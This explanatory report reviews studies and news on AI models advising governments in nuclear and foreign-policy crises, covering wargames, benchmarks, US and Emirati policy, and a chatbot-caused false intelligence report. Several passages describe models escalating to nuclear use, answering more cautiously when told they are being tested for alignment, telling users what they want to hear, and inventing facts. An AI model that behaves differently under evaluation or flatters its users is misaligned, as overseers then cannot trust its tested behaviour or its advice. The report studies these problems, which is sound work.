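On each turn a model assessed the situation and the opponent's credibility, then predicted the opponent's next move. It announced the action it intended to take and chose the action it would actually take, which could be different. Both sides moved at the same time. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital, described in words without numbers. At the nuclear levels there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance of an accident, in which the computer replaced the chosen action with one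 up to three steps higher. Only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended.

The table gives the highest level each model reached in its 14 appearances, counting both sides of the game it played against itself. The counts were calculated from Payne's percentages.

| Model | Nuclear use, or a higher step | Threat to destroy cities, or a higher step | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
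| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 of 14 | 5 of 14 | 2, both by accident |

Eight of the 30 options were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender. No model ever chose one, even when it was losing badly. Models sometimes scaled back their violence, but the mildest action any of them took was to return all forces to their starting positions, an option that made up about 7 per cent of choices. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear threats and strikes.

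GPT-5.2 was so restrained in games without a deadline that it lost all of them to the other models, but when there was a deadline it crossed the nuclear threshold in every game and won three-quarters of them. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with different stories, and that in some of these the player's regime or country was about to be destroyed. But GPT-5.2 also escalated sharply in two deadline scenarios about minerals and disputed territory, so the threat of destruction can't be the whole explanation. Real crises usually have deadlines, so a test without one could make a model look much safer than it is.

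The models' predictions matter too, because officials want to know what the other side will do next. On a scale that ran to 1,000, Claude came within 50 points of the opponent's actual move in 66 per cent of its predictions, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 51 per cent for Gemini. GPT-5.2 tended to predict more restraint than its opponents showed. However, the opponents were other language models, and nobody knows whether the predictions would be as good for a foreign government. The same doubt applies when a model plays the adversary in an exercise for officials. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a game in which ChatGPT played Russia against fifteen NATO defence attachés and senior military representatives. ChatGPT could be a demanding opponent for them even if it didn't make the decisions Moscow would.

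### Did the rules cause the escalation?

Payne reports nuclear use in 95 per cent of games, while Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* puts it at about 75 per cent. The two figures probably count different things. Payne counts a game if either side used nuclear weapons, whereas 75 per cent is close to the share of individual appearances in the table that reached that level (32 of 42, or 76 per cent). Even the lower figure may be too high, because Payne's scale places the threat to destroy cities above limited nuclear use. A player who jumped straight to that threat without firing anything would still count as having used a nuclear weapon.

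The accidents complicate the results further. *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, counts 46 accidents across the 21 games and objects that Payne includes them in the models' totals. Payne does state that accidents caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars. In one of those games, Gemini had predicted a nuclear threat on the final turn, which Payne treats as a disastrous misjudgement. But GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning, which is a threat, and the computer turned it into a strike.

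The scoring raises a larger problem. A player gained territory by choosing a higher step than its opponent, in proportion to the gap, and a big enough lead won the game. Civilian deaths did not affect who won. A player that made a concession would therefore lose territory unless its opponent also conceded, and would gain nothing else that counted towards winning. In one scenario, both players were told that success required "decisive nuclear action". A refusal to concede may therefore show only that the models were playing to win under these rules.

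League and Dawson (2026), analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, got a different result with different rules in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* They put AI players in a border crisis between two nuclear powers and let them set their own goals. The players found ways out of the crisis, even after one side received extra nuclear weapons. In a third version, League and Dawson told the side with the extra weapons to settle the dispute on its own terms, and nuclear strikes followed. They ran each version only a few times. They also let players write their own moves, whereas Payne's players chose from a menu, so they could not say which difference mattered.

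Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, attribute the models' escalation to their training data. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons. Officials discuss their doubts in private, so models can't learn from those discussions. Panda and Reddie also think nothing can be learned from these games about how human leaders would behave. That is a sound objection to substituting models for human players, but not to using the games to test the models.

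Payne anticipated the objection that the Cold War details primed the models to act like Cold War leaders. Each model kept its own style whichever side it played, and the three models behaved differently despite receiving identical descriptions. The set-up therefore did not dictate everything, but these differences can't rule out that it affected how far all three escalated, because they all played under the same scoring.

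League and Dawson propose varying the goals and the format of the moves across a few hundred runs of a single model to find out which drives the escalation. The answer would be useful to officials because, if goals drive it, a minister who asks how to win a dispute may get far more dangerous advice than one who asks how to end it.

### The same question asked five times

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, published in August 2026 by researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington and the company Scale AI, is closer to a test of advice because the model recommends a course of action to a named country. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, about half of them on escalation and the rest on arms control, acquiring nuclear weapons and stopping others from acquiring them. Changing the country and adding sentences turned these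 into 9,514 questions. Eight models answered each question five times, giving about 380,000 answers.

In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear weapons. The two nuclear options together ranged from 8 per cent of answers for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended only a threat. No model recommended using nuclear weapons in 2 per cent or more of its answers, and Claude never did. These results contrast sharply with those of Payne's games, but the models were different versions, and the benchmark had no opponent and no score to win.

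All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. A model that gave its most common answer 85 per cent of the time on every question would give five identical answers about 44 per cent of the time (0.85⁵), and someone who asked it twice would get two different recommendations about a quarter of the time. At that constant rate, at least four of the five answers would agree on 84 per cent of questions. The actual figure was 67 per cent, so the models must have been quite consistent on some questions and split almost evenly between answers on others.

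| Model | All five answers agreed | Mixed nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |

Disagreement over which kind of conventional pressure to apply might not trouble a minister much. The last column is more worrying, because it shows the number of questions on which the same model sometimes recommended a nuclear option and sometimes did not. For DeepSeek, 78 per cent of nuclear recommendations came from such questions. An action officer who received one of these recommendations and asked again might well get different advice, but someone who asked only once would not know that.

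A model that answers consistently does not necessarily give good advice. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation. It recommended no escalation in 58 per cent of its answers, more than any other model, but it also recommended using nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9 per cent.

A model's behaviour on one subject was also a poor guide to its behaviour on another. Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis, yet it advised against joining arms control agreements more often than five of the other seven models. All eight almost always advised countries against building nuclear weapons. An agency that tested a model only on crises could easily misjudge what it would advise in an arms control negotiation.

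### The country, the language and one extra sentence

The advice also depended on which country was asking. Averaged over the eight models, the nuclear options made up 31 per cent of recommendations to North Korea, 20 per cent to Pakistan and about 10 per cent to the United States. The designers don't call this bias, because countries have different nuclear policies and the models sometimes cited them. In a sample of answers for China, a quarter mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

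An earlier benchmark from the same think tank, summarised in CSIS's *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions*, covered 400 scenarios on war, alliances and cooperation. Some models recommended escalation much more than others. For example, Elbaum and Panter note that a small version of Llama 3.1 did so far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All the models were more likely to recommend escalation to the United States, Britain and France than to Russia or China. This pattern did not recur in the later benchmark, where the United States had the lowest nuclear rate and France was level with Russia. The change may be due to newer models or to the later benchmark's narrower question, since a model could advise the United States to send ships and still advise it against a nuclear threat.

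The language a model works in can matter more than the country. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed state on the last move of a board game against an opponent that could not retaliate. The instructions said that the leaders expected to win, and they mentioned neither civilians nor ethics. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in these shares of 30 runs:

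| The state's position | Asked in English | Asked in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Losing, and can win only by launching | 97% | 90% |
| Level with its opponent | 93% | 17% |
| Certain to win without launching | 40% | 0% |

When the model worked in Japanese, its answers often included the moral consequences of a launch without prompting. Mistranslation is unlikely to explain the lower launch rate in Japanese, because the rate also fell when the question was in English and the model was told to reason in Japanese. The instruction itself also had a large effect. When Touchent told the model to reason in English, as it normally would have, its launch rate in the position it was certain to win rose from 40 to 93 per cent. Five other models, including GPT-5.2, recommended a launch in most runs whatever the language.

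The game was artificial, and Touchent deliberately made launching the best move under its rules, but the results are still worth comparing with the benchmark's. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the model that most often recommended no escalation in the benchmark. In Touchent's game, it launched in every English run where it was not already winning, and in 53 per cent of those where it was. A government that had read only one of the two studies would badly misjudge the model.

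Models also answer differently when told they are being tested. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to play a country's leader and rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The scenarios varied the chance of success, domestic support, civilian and military deaths, and economic cost. Half the questions began with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values". This sentence cut the average score from 20.7 to 7.3, and scores fell for all 20 models.

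The sentence also changed what the answers depended on. The chance of success had the largest influence on 17 of the models without the sentence, while civilian deaths had the largest influence on 12 with it. This was mainly because the models gave less weight to success and public support, and there was no clear general increase in the weight they gave to civilian lives. Chupilkin does not conclude that the models were deceiving anyone. But the result means that a model that recognises a safety test may give more cautious answers in it than it would in a ministry, and the scenarios in these studies are often easy to recognise as tests.

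### Can users make a model more cautious?

Elbaum and Panter think the alarm about escalation is exaggerated, because ordinary users can reduce escalation without technical skill. They repeated the 14-day crisis from the 2024 study with one small model, Mistral 7B, and scored each nation's actions from −2 for steps such as peace talks to 60 for nuclear attack. They then changed the instructions or lowered the "temperature", which controls how randomly the model chooses each word.

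| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | |
| Short summary of research on escalation | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Instruction to weigh goals against unwanted reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Instruction to think about de-escalation first | 2.76 | 57% |

Giving the model facts about escalation reduced escalation much less than telling it to think about avoiding it. That instruction also eliminated nuclear attacks, which were already rare. Elbaum and Panter deliberately chose a model with little safety training, and they argue that methods that reduce escalation in such a model should also work on better ones. That is plausible, but they ran each version only ten times and did not test a second model.

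A lower score does not necessarily mean better advice, since a nation that gave in to every demand would have received a very low score. The researchers acknowledge that they did not measure whether the nations achieved their aims. Lowering the temperature makes a model repeat its most likely answer, which helps only if that answer is sensible.

The wording of a prompt can also make some models more likely to recommend a nuclear strike. In the nuclear benchmark, adding sentences that said the country's survival was in danger and that a nuclear strike was a possible response raised the rate of nuclear recommendations by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM. It made no significant difference to the other five models. In a real emergency, such statements might be true, and an aide might easily include them when drafting a question.

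### Advice without a right answer

None of these studies can show whether a recommendation was correct. In *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, Pozniak and Sania (2026) explain why correctness is hard to judge. The possible actions in foreign policy are practically unlimited, governments hide their intentions, and nobody can observe what would have happened after a different decision. Officials also have several goals, such as security, prosperity and re-election, so they may disagree about what counts as success. Pozniak and Sania screened about 80,000 papers on AI and related subjects published between 2018 and April 2026, and found only 12 that tested AI on foreign policy decisions or close substitutes for them.

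*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compares the choices of six models with those of American graduate students in four simulations, including disputes over Greenland and Taiwan. The models received the same briefings and options as the students. They picked the same action as the students 25 to 54 per cent of the time in the first round and 16 to 33 per cent in the second. Each decision offered three to six options, so random picks would have matched the students' choices about 17 to 33 per cent of the time, roughly the same as the models' second-round rate.

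Whether the models agreed with the students does not show whether their advice was good. The more telling finding is that the models justified their choices mostly in terms of stability, cooperation and reducing risk, while the severity of the actions they chose rose significantly between the rounds. The students' choices also became somewhat more severe. A minister who read only the models' explanations could think the advice was milder than it was.

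The multiple-choice format is another weakness, though the nuclear benchmark paper defends it on practical grounds. Fixed options make it possible to change one detail at a time and compare hundreds of thousands of answers. The paper also points out that military planners do give leaders a short list of courses of action. A further test repeated a sample of questions with "None of the above" as an extra choice, to check what the lists left out. Models chose it in 19 per cent of the escalation answers and 39 per cent of the others. Most of their alternatives combined the listed options or attached conditions to them. In arms control, every alternative was some form of conditional cooperation, which a diplomat would probably have wanted on the list.

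Most of the tests also had the model decide as a leader, whereas a real adviser writes for someone who may ignore the advice. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," Payne says in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), adding that models already advise human strategists and shape their discussions. Advisers usually set out several options with their risks. A model that picks the most aggressive option when it must choose might still describe every option fairly, and these tests would not measure that.

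Developers had replaced most of the tested models by the end of 2026. Payne saw some continuity because the three companies' models had shown similar styles in earlier, simpler games. The benchmark's designers are more cautious and say their findings hold only for the versions they tested. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to any current model. The sensitivity to wording is more likely to last. Researchers have found it repeatedly since 2024, and Chupilkin found it in models released in 2026.

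Pozniak and Sania suggest dividing the work into smaller tasks that people can check and then recombine. Researchers can test whether a model finds the relevant treaty clause or correctly lists a country's past responses to sanctions, even if they can't test whether it should have advised a blockade.

### Guessing and agreeing with the user

A crisis adviser must also recognize the limits of its knowledge, but League and Dawson warn that models invent facts, especially over long exchanges, while sounding confident. Some of the players in their games also seemed to repeat history from memory. In a set of games about the Napoleonic Wars, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. A model that does this could treat a new crisis as a repeat of a famous old one, which was also a risk for users of CASCON.

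The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess on factual questions. It takes the questions a model did not answer correctly and counts how often the model gave a wrong answer instead of a reply such as "I don't know."

An invented example shows why this rate matters. Suppose two models can each correctly answer 60 of a minister's 100 questions. The first guesses wrongly on 60 per cent of the other 40 and replies "I don't know" to the rest, so 24 of its 84 answers, or 29 per cent, are wrong. The second guesses wrongly on 5 per cent of the 40, giving two wrong answers and replying "I don't know" to 38 questions. The minister can rely on nearly all of the second model's answers, though it may seem less helpful.

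Models may also tell users what they want to hear. Chupilkin cites research by Sharma and colleagues (2024), who found that models adjust their answers to a user's beliefs. Leaders would struggle to notice, since many of their human advisers do the same. The crisis studies offer almost no evidence on whether models do this. In the nuclear benchmark, every question about arms control or acquiring weapons included a local official's opinion, so the designers could not tell what difference it made. A simple test would be to give a model the same crisis twice, once from a minister who favours a blockade and once from a minister who opposes it, and compare the recommendations.

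### A memo on Iran

Alex de Waal, a researcher on war and famine, tried a more realistic task, described in the World Peace Foundation's *Should President Trump Have Consulted Claude on Iran?* After the United States joined Israel in attacking Iran in 2026, de Waal asked Claude to write the memo that the national security adviser might have sent the president beforehand. It was to use only material public by 26 February, cover the possible outcomes and the risks of Iranian retaliation, and run to 2,000 words. Claude took about four minutes and gave four scenarios:

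| Scenario | Probability |
|---|---|
| Rapid political collapse in Iran | 10–15% |
| Prolonged regional war | 40–50% |
| Stalemate, with hardliners strengthened | 35–45% |
| A deal with factions of the Revolutionary Guards | Close to zero |

The memo predicted that Iran would close the Strait of Hormuz without waiting for the military situation to become clear. It warned that the United States and Israel had different aims and that, before the operation began, they needed to settle whose target list would govern. De Waal had asked only about the consequences of attacking, but Claude also suggested alternatives, including covert sabotage, tighter sanctions and stronger security commitments to Israel. An adviser could have used these as a checklist, much as the players at George Mason said they would have used GPT-4's suggestions.

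The memo is less convincing as a forecast. De Waal checked that every source it cited dated from 26 February or earlier, but later information could still have influenced what Claude wrote. De Waal also already knew about the attack and asked specifically about retaliation, which may have directed the memo towards the dangers that mattered. The scenarios also overlap. A long regional war could end in a stalemate that strengthened the hardliners, and it would then be unclear which scenario's probability to score.

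At 2,000 words, the memo is also far longer than the briefings Reagan's aides could expect to give him. Somebody would have had to shorten it, and could have kept either the warning about the strait or the 10 to 15 per cent chance of a quick collapse. De Waal does not know what advice President Trump received, so the memo can't be compared with it. A fairer trial would have Claude write the memo before the decision, with outcomes defined clearly enough for someone else to score, as the EMBERS project did with its forecasts of protests.

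## AI advice inside governments in 2025 and 2026

De Waal's memo on Iran was an outsider's experiment, but the American forces fighting that war were already using Claude. According to people familiar with the matter, cited in a press report in the AI Incident Database, US Central Command used Claude for intelligence assessments, target identification and battle simulations. The command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, declined to comment on specific systems.

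AI advice can reach a senior official by three routes. A leader may ask a chatbot directly, an action officer may use one to write a paper that goes up the chain of command, or an analyst may use one to prepare an intelligence report. There is little public evidence that leaders use chatbots directly. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper *Dagens industri* in August 2025 that he often used ChatGPT and a French rival, Le Chat, for a second opinion. His spokesman said he did not give them sensitive information, which would rule out most questions about a live crisis. There is better evidence for the other two routes, most of it from the United States.

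### The American policy of June 2026

President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. It replaced a Biden administration memorandum and required the armed forces and intelligence agencies to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals without delay". Agencies had until 3 September to write a policy for governing AI in national security systems and a plan for a test range. A classified annex was due by the same date. Agencies had until 3 October to speed up purchases of new models, agree on standard test methods and create a training course.

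The memorandum does not mention intelligence briefings, crisis advice or lists of options for the president. Commanders and agency heads remain "responsible and accountable", but the duties in that passage concern free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and privacy. The memorandum does not make anyone specifically responsible for whether a model's advice is sound.

Its definition of reliability has a similar gap. A reliable system performs "as required, without failure, under given conditions". Engineers can apply that to a radar or to a model that translates cables, because they can check whether the output is correct. They would struggle to apply it to a model that recommends a blockade, because such advice has no agreed right answer.

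The short training course could help, but it might also make cautious beginners overconfident unless it gives them practice at catching a model's mistakes. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to follow its advice.

The White House also wanted to prevent companies from switching off or altering systems the military depends on without the government's approval. This rule probably reflects the White House's quarrel with Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, say contract talks between Anthropic and the Pentagon broke down over autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Trump then ordered agencies to stop working with the company. The rule also matters for advice, because a new version of a model may recommend something different in the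 same crisis, and officials would want to know that the version had changed.

Outsiders disagree about the memorandum's main effect. The privacy group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), dismisses the memorandum's promises on constitutional rights as lip service. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, groups it with an executive order of the same week and sees a "more cautious, custodial stance". Both readings have some support in the text, which orders both faster adoption and more testing. Much will depend on the annex, which isn't public, and on whether Congress funds the test range.

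### Chatbots for the staff

The Pentagon began giving its staff chatbots before the memorandum. In December 2025 it opened GenAI.mil, a website where they can use commercial models, starting with Google's Gemini. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth followed in January 2026 with a strategy for putting leading models "directly in the hands of our three million civilian and military personnel", at every level of classification, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues quote another line from the strategy: "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment."

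Those three million people include the action officers who write for Hegseth and the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Some of these officers have probably used a chatbot to summarise cables or draft a paper. But the number of people with access is a poor measure of AI's role in advice to leaders, because a staff member may use the same website to tidy up a travel claim or to draft the options for a cabinet-level meeting. The Pentagon has not shown how often staff use it for work like drafting those options.

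### Software in military headquarters

Commanders more clearly rely on the Maven Smart System, whose main contractor is the software company Palantir. Maven began as a project to recognise objects in drone footage. In an interview with the Carnegie Endowment, the journalist Katrina Manson describes how the colonel behind it pushed for a much broader tool, a shared digital map of the battlefield with AI built in. The idea was controversial within his team, partly because the services already had many such maps.

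*Coalition Operations*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says American commands now use Maven widely. It examines four uses for this kind of software among allies: building a shared picture of the battlefield, supporting decisions about targets, working out which secrets each ally may see, and translating. Some allied headquarters had been using "enormous spreadsheets" to track the limits each country sets on its own troops. NATO adopted its version of Maven quickly, getting initial security approval in six months, while American networks can take 18.

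Most of this work links and gathers information, as McNamara wanted WWMCCS to do in 1962. Commanders have much less reason to trust software that generates options, since none of the six tools in the Air Force experiment was ready for planning staffs.

Some companies already sell AI planning tools to military headquarters. Cory Ondrejka, chief technology officer of one of them, Onebrief, warns in *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It* (2026) that failures in planning software are harder to notice than cyber failures, and may come to light only in the crisis the software was supposed to help with. A tool might be confidently wrong about an enemy's options, or show "false certainty to a commander who has minutes to act". Ondrejka wants the government to pay for tests of such software and admits that his company could profit from them. His warning is still credible, because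 a seller has little to gain from exaggerating the failures of its own kind of product.

### Intelligence reports and the president's briefing

In a speech in April 2026, the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said the agency had run more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Government Executive (2026). Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) reports that no person took part in writing it. Ellis expected every analyst's software to include AI "co-workers" within a couple of years, and officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade.

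According to Simple News Channel's *CIA is trusting AI to help analyze* (2026), a repost of a press report, these co-workers would draft key judgments, test conclusions and look for trends. Ellis promised that "human beings are the ones making key decisions". But key judgments are the short conclusions at the front of an intelligence assessment, and a busy official may read nothing else. If a model drafts them, it can largely determine which points are treated as important, even if an analyst still decides whether to publish. Beal's 1984 argument that nobody can summarise a crisis neutrally also applies to models.

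Using AI to test conclusions could be valuable if it finds objections the analyst missed, but it is much less useful if the same model wrote the draft. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, warns that AI assessments "sound authoritative", so analysts may give them too much weight. It also warns that models produce many convincing but wrong hypotheses, which spread as analysts share their work.

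These tools would reach the president most directly through the President's Daily Brief, a highly classified summary that the intelligence agencies prepare each day. No public evidence establishes that AI has written any of it. The first AI-generated report could have gone to the White House or to a few people testing the software. Analysts could also write every word of an item in the brief themselves but use a model to sort the reports behind it, in which case the model would have selected the evidence the president read about.

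The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, oversees the agencies that produce the brief. In October 2026 he also took charge of AI policy at the White House (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). He is therefore well placed to set rules for AI in the brief, but he is also responsible for spreading the technology through the agencies.

### An AI member of the Emirati cabinet

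The United Arab Emirates has the most explicit arrangement for AI to advise ministers. On 20 June 2025 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, announced that a "National Artificial Intelligence System" would become an advisory member of the cabinet, according to The National's *Sheikh Mohammed announces AI system to become advisory UAE Cabinet member* (2025). The official text, Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces changes in the UAE government*, also gives the system a place on a ministerial council that prepares policy and on the boards of all federal bodies and government companies. The system was to start supporting decisions and analysing them in real time in January 2026.

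The UAE government appears to have gone ahead with its National Artificial Intelligence System. Middle East AI News' *AI advisors for all UAE government* says the cabinet had already held successful trials, and the outlet's later *UAE puts AI transformation at the heart of government* describes the system as in use on federal boards since January. An official page, Abu Dhabi Media Office's *National Artificial Intelligence System*, refers to it in the present tense as an advisory member. These sources establish that the system has a formal place, but none gives an example of its advice, names the model behind it, or identifies a decision that ministers changed after consulting it.

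The news from 2026 is mostly about administration. In April Sheikh Mohammed renamed the ministerial council the AI and Development Council and put it in charge of expanding AI across federal operations, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid renames Ministerial Development Council to AI and Development Council*. In May the cabinet chose the first government services to hand over to AI agents, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*. These steps may matter a great deal to people who use government services, but they are not evidence that the system advises on war.

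Using one system at every level also risks repeating the same errors. The council reviews policies from federal bodies and makes recommendations to the cabinet, so the system could advise on the same proposal three times. Suppose three independent reviewers each catch 80 per cent of serious flaws. Only 0.8 per cent would get past all three (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), but 20 per cent would get through if one system did all three reviews with the same blind spots each time. Ministers might still be reassured that the proposal had passed three checks. The people on each board can reduce this risk only if they do their own checking.

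Even less is public about China. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite a review of Chinese military procurement documents that found sustained interest in detecting American naval and space assets. They also cite a press investigation into an alleged deal to trade Russian combat data from Ukraine for Chinese AI capacity. Both sources concern China's armed forces, and neither shows whether AI helps write the documents President Xi Jinping reads.

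### A false report about a Chinese ship

The clearest known case of AI advice going wrong in a crisis comes from the war with Iran. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, reported for CNN that an intelligence report spread through the American military that spring, claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The military made plans to intercept the ship.

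According to the extract in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), armed Americans were preparing to board the ship and military aircraft were in the air before officials looked more closely at the report. They then learned that its author, an analyst at a special operations command, had used a chatbot that misidentified the cargo. Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026) adds that the analyst worked for Special Operations Command Pacific and had asked the chatbot to analyse the ship's manifest. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying.

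The account comes from four anonymous sources, with different pairs of them supplying different details. One source said the report was "entirely false" and had "almost started a war". Investigators could check whether the report was wrong about the cargo, but the claim about war is a guess about how China would have reacted to a boarding. It is also unclear from the public accounts how far up the chain of command the plan went, so the case does not show that a minister or the president acted on the chatbot's answer.

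If the account is right, the chatbot supplied one wrong fact but recommended nothing, and people worked out the dangerous response themselves. Tests in which a model chooses between peace talks and a missile strike would not detect this kind of failure, because a model could choose peace talks every time and still misread a manifest.

The officers who received the report apparently did not know at first that a chatbot had contributed to it. The KGB's stations had caused a similar problem by passing on newspaper stories without naming the source. The wartime setting may also have made the error more believable.

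The final check worked, but relying on such late checks would be risky when millions of people have access to chatbots. Suppose one in a thousand of the Pentagon's three million staff, or 3,000 people, each use a chatbot for one intelligence report a week. If 1 per cent of the reports contain a serious false claim, that makes 30 a week. Reviewers who catch 95 per cent of them would still miss about 78 a year. Most of those would probably do no harm, but a single false report about a Chinese ship could.

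Common standards would make the reviewers' job easier. The Jerusalem Post reported that American officials had told CNN that different parts of the government were using different tools under different orders and safety standards. So a reader told that a report came from "an AI tool" may not know whether anyone has tested that tool on shipping documents.

### Checking under pressure at Minab

A missile strike on a school in the Iranian town of Minab in late February 2026 raised a related question about human checks. It killed more than 150 people, most of them children. According to Particle.news' *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School*, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that American forces had used "a variety of advanced AI tools" in choosing targets and that humans had approved the strike.

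Whether AI contributed to the mistake is disputed. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the campaign who blame human error. Air Force Times reports that sources told CNN the coordinates came from outdated information supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a *Los Angeles Times* report that the two main failures investigators found were that officers had missed a note from an intelligence analyst and that computer systems did not share information. These accounts are fairly consistent, and all of them could be true even if no AI system picked the school.

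Critics have focused on speed. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. The time available to check each target depended on how many people were checking and when they started. Fifty teams working around the clock could have spent 72 minutes on each target, and planners may have examined many of them before the war. Members of Congress asked whether a human had verified this target. Cooper said that humans approved the strike, but that leaves the question open because an officer can approve a target without looking for new evidence about it.

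More time might not have helped either, because an officer who checks a target against the same outdated database that produced it will find that the two agree. The missed note was valuable because it came from a different source. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported that witnesses at a hearing in September told Congress that human approval may not be enough when AI leaves people less time to step in. Judging by Minab, the person approving a target needs a separate source of information as well as time.

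### What practitioners expect and fear

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues surveyed 111 national security practitioners for the Institute for Security and Technology between 30 April and 15 July 2026. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, supported the work. Of the respondents, 87 per cent had worked for the American government, for a median of ten years. A third of those had worked in the Executive Office of the President, so many had seen first-hand how advice reaches senior policymakers.

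| View | Share | Who answered |
|---|---|---|
| Only humans should decide to use nuclear weapons | 96% | Whole sample |
| Intelligence analysis and early warning are among the functions that could gain most from AI | 73% | Whole sample |
| AI speeding up operations beyond commanders' control is a top-three military concern | 62% | Whole sample |
| False intelligence made by AI is a top-three information threat | 55% | Whole sample |
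| AI will raise the risk of escalation between the United States and China | 54% | Whole sample |
| Wrong or ambiguous AI-assisted warnings are a top nuclear risk | 62% | 42 people |
| Automation bias under time pressure is a top nuclear risk | 62% | 42 people |

The respondents hope AI will help most by reading more intelligence than analysts can, but they fear it will make serious errors and put false intelligence in front of leaders. Several wrote that AI's value depends on a human checking its work. That is sensible, but checking uses up some of the time that AI saves. An analyst who checks only the cables the model cites saves more time but would miss anything important that the model left out.

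They also seem to want both faster and slower responses. Some 59 per cent named slow responses to AI-driven threats as one of the biggest gaps in American defences. These views are compatible if officials want to patch a hacked network within minutes but take hours to decide whether to retaliate.

The fear of false intelligence has some recent support. In July 2026 Google briefly offered a tool that let anyone create fake satellite images. Within a day, according to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, people were circulating fake pictures of fires on Kharg Island, Iran's main oil terminal. The respondents answered before CNN published its story about the Chinese ship, so the story cannot have prompted their concern, although a few may have heard about the incident at work.

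Half of the 42 people who answered were concerned about adding AI to nuclear command and control, while 21 per cent were positive. In the report's foreword, the retired general Jack Shanahan and the institute's head, Philip Reiner, say that American policy keeps AI out of launch decisions but that the military is adding it to the layers that provide warning and decision support. The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 began in those layers. A president could make the launch decision without AI but still rely on it for information about an incoming attack.

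Respondents' median forecast for AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in every field was 2032. They disagreed widely about how likely AI is to be operating outside human control within ten years. The median estimate was 33 per cent, and the middle half of the answers ran from 15 to 75 per cent.

The survey is good evidence that experienced people hold these fears, but poor evidence of how common they are. The institute recruited respondents through its own networks and recommendations from them, which probably attracted people already interested in AI's risks. Shanahan and Reiner suggest that the size of the sample guards against bias, but a larger sample from the same networks would not remove such a bias. The nuclear results are even less reliable because they come from only 42 people. In a random sample of that size, a result of 62 per cent would still have a margin of error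 of about 15 points either way.

### Has AI advice changed a leader's decision?

No public evidence shows that AI advice has changed a head of government's decision in a crisis, but it may have done so undetected. Governments keep briefings secret, and a paper that an action officer wrote with a chatbot may look the same as one written without it. The officer's superior may not know that a chatbot was used, and the leader is even less likely to know.

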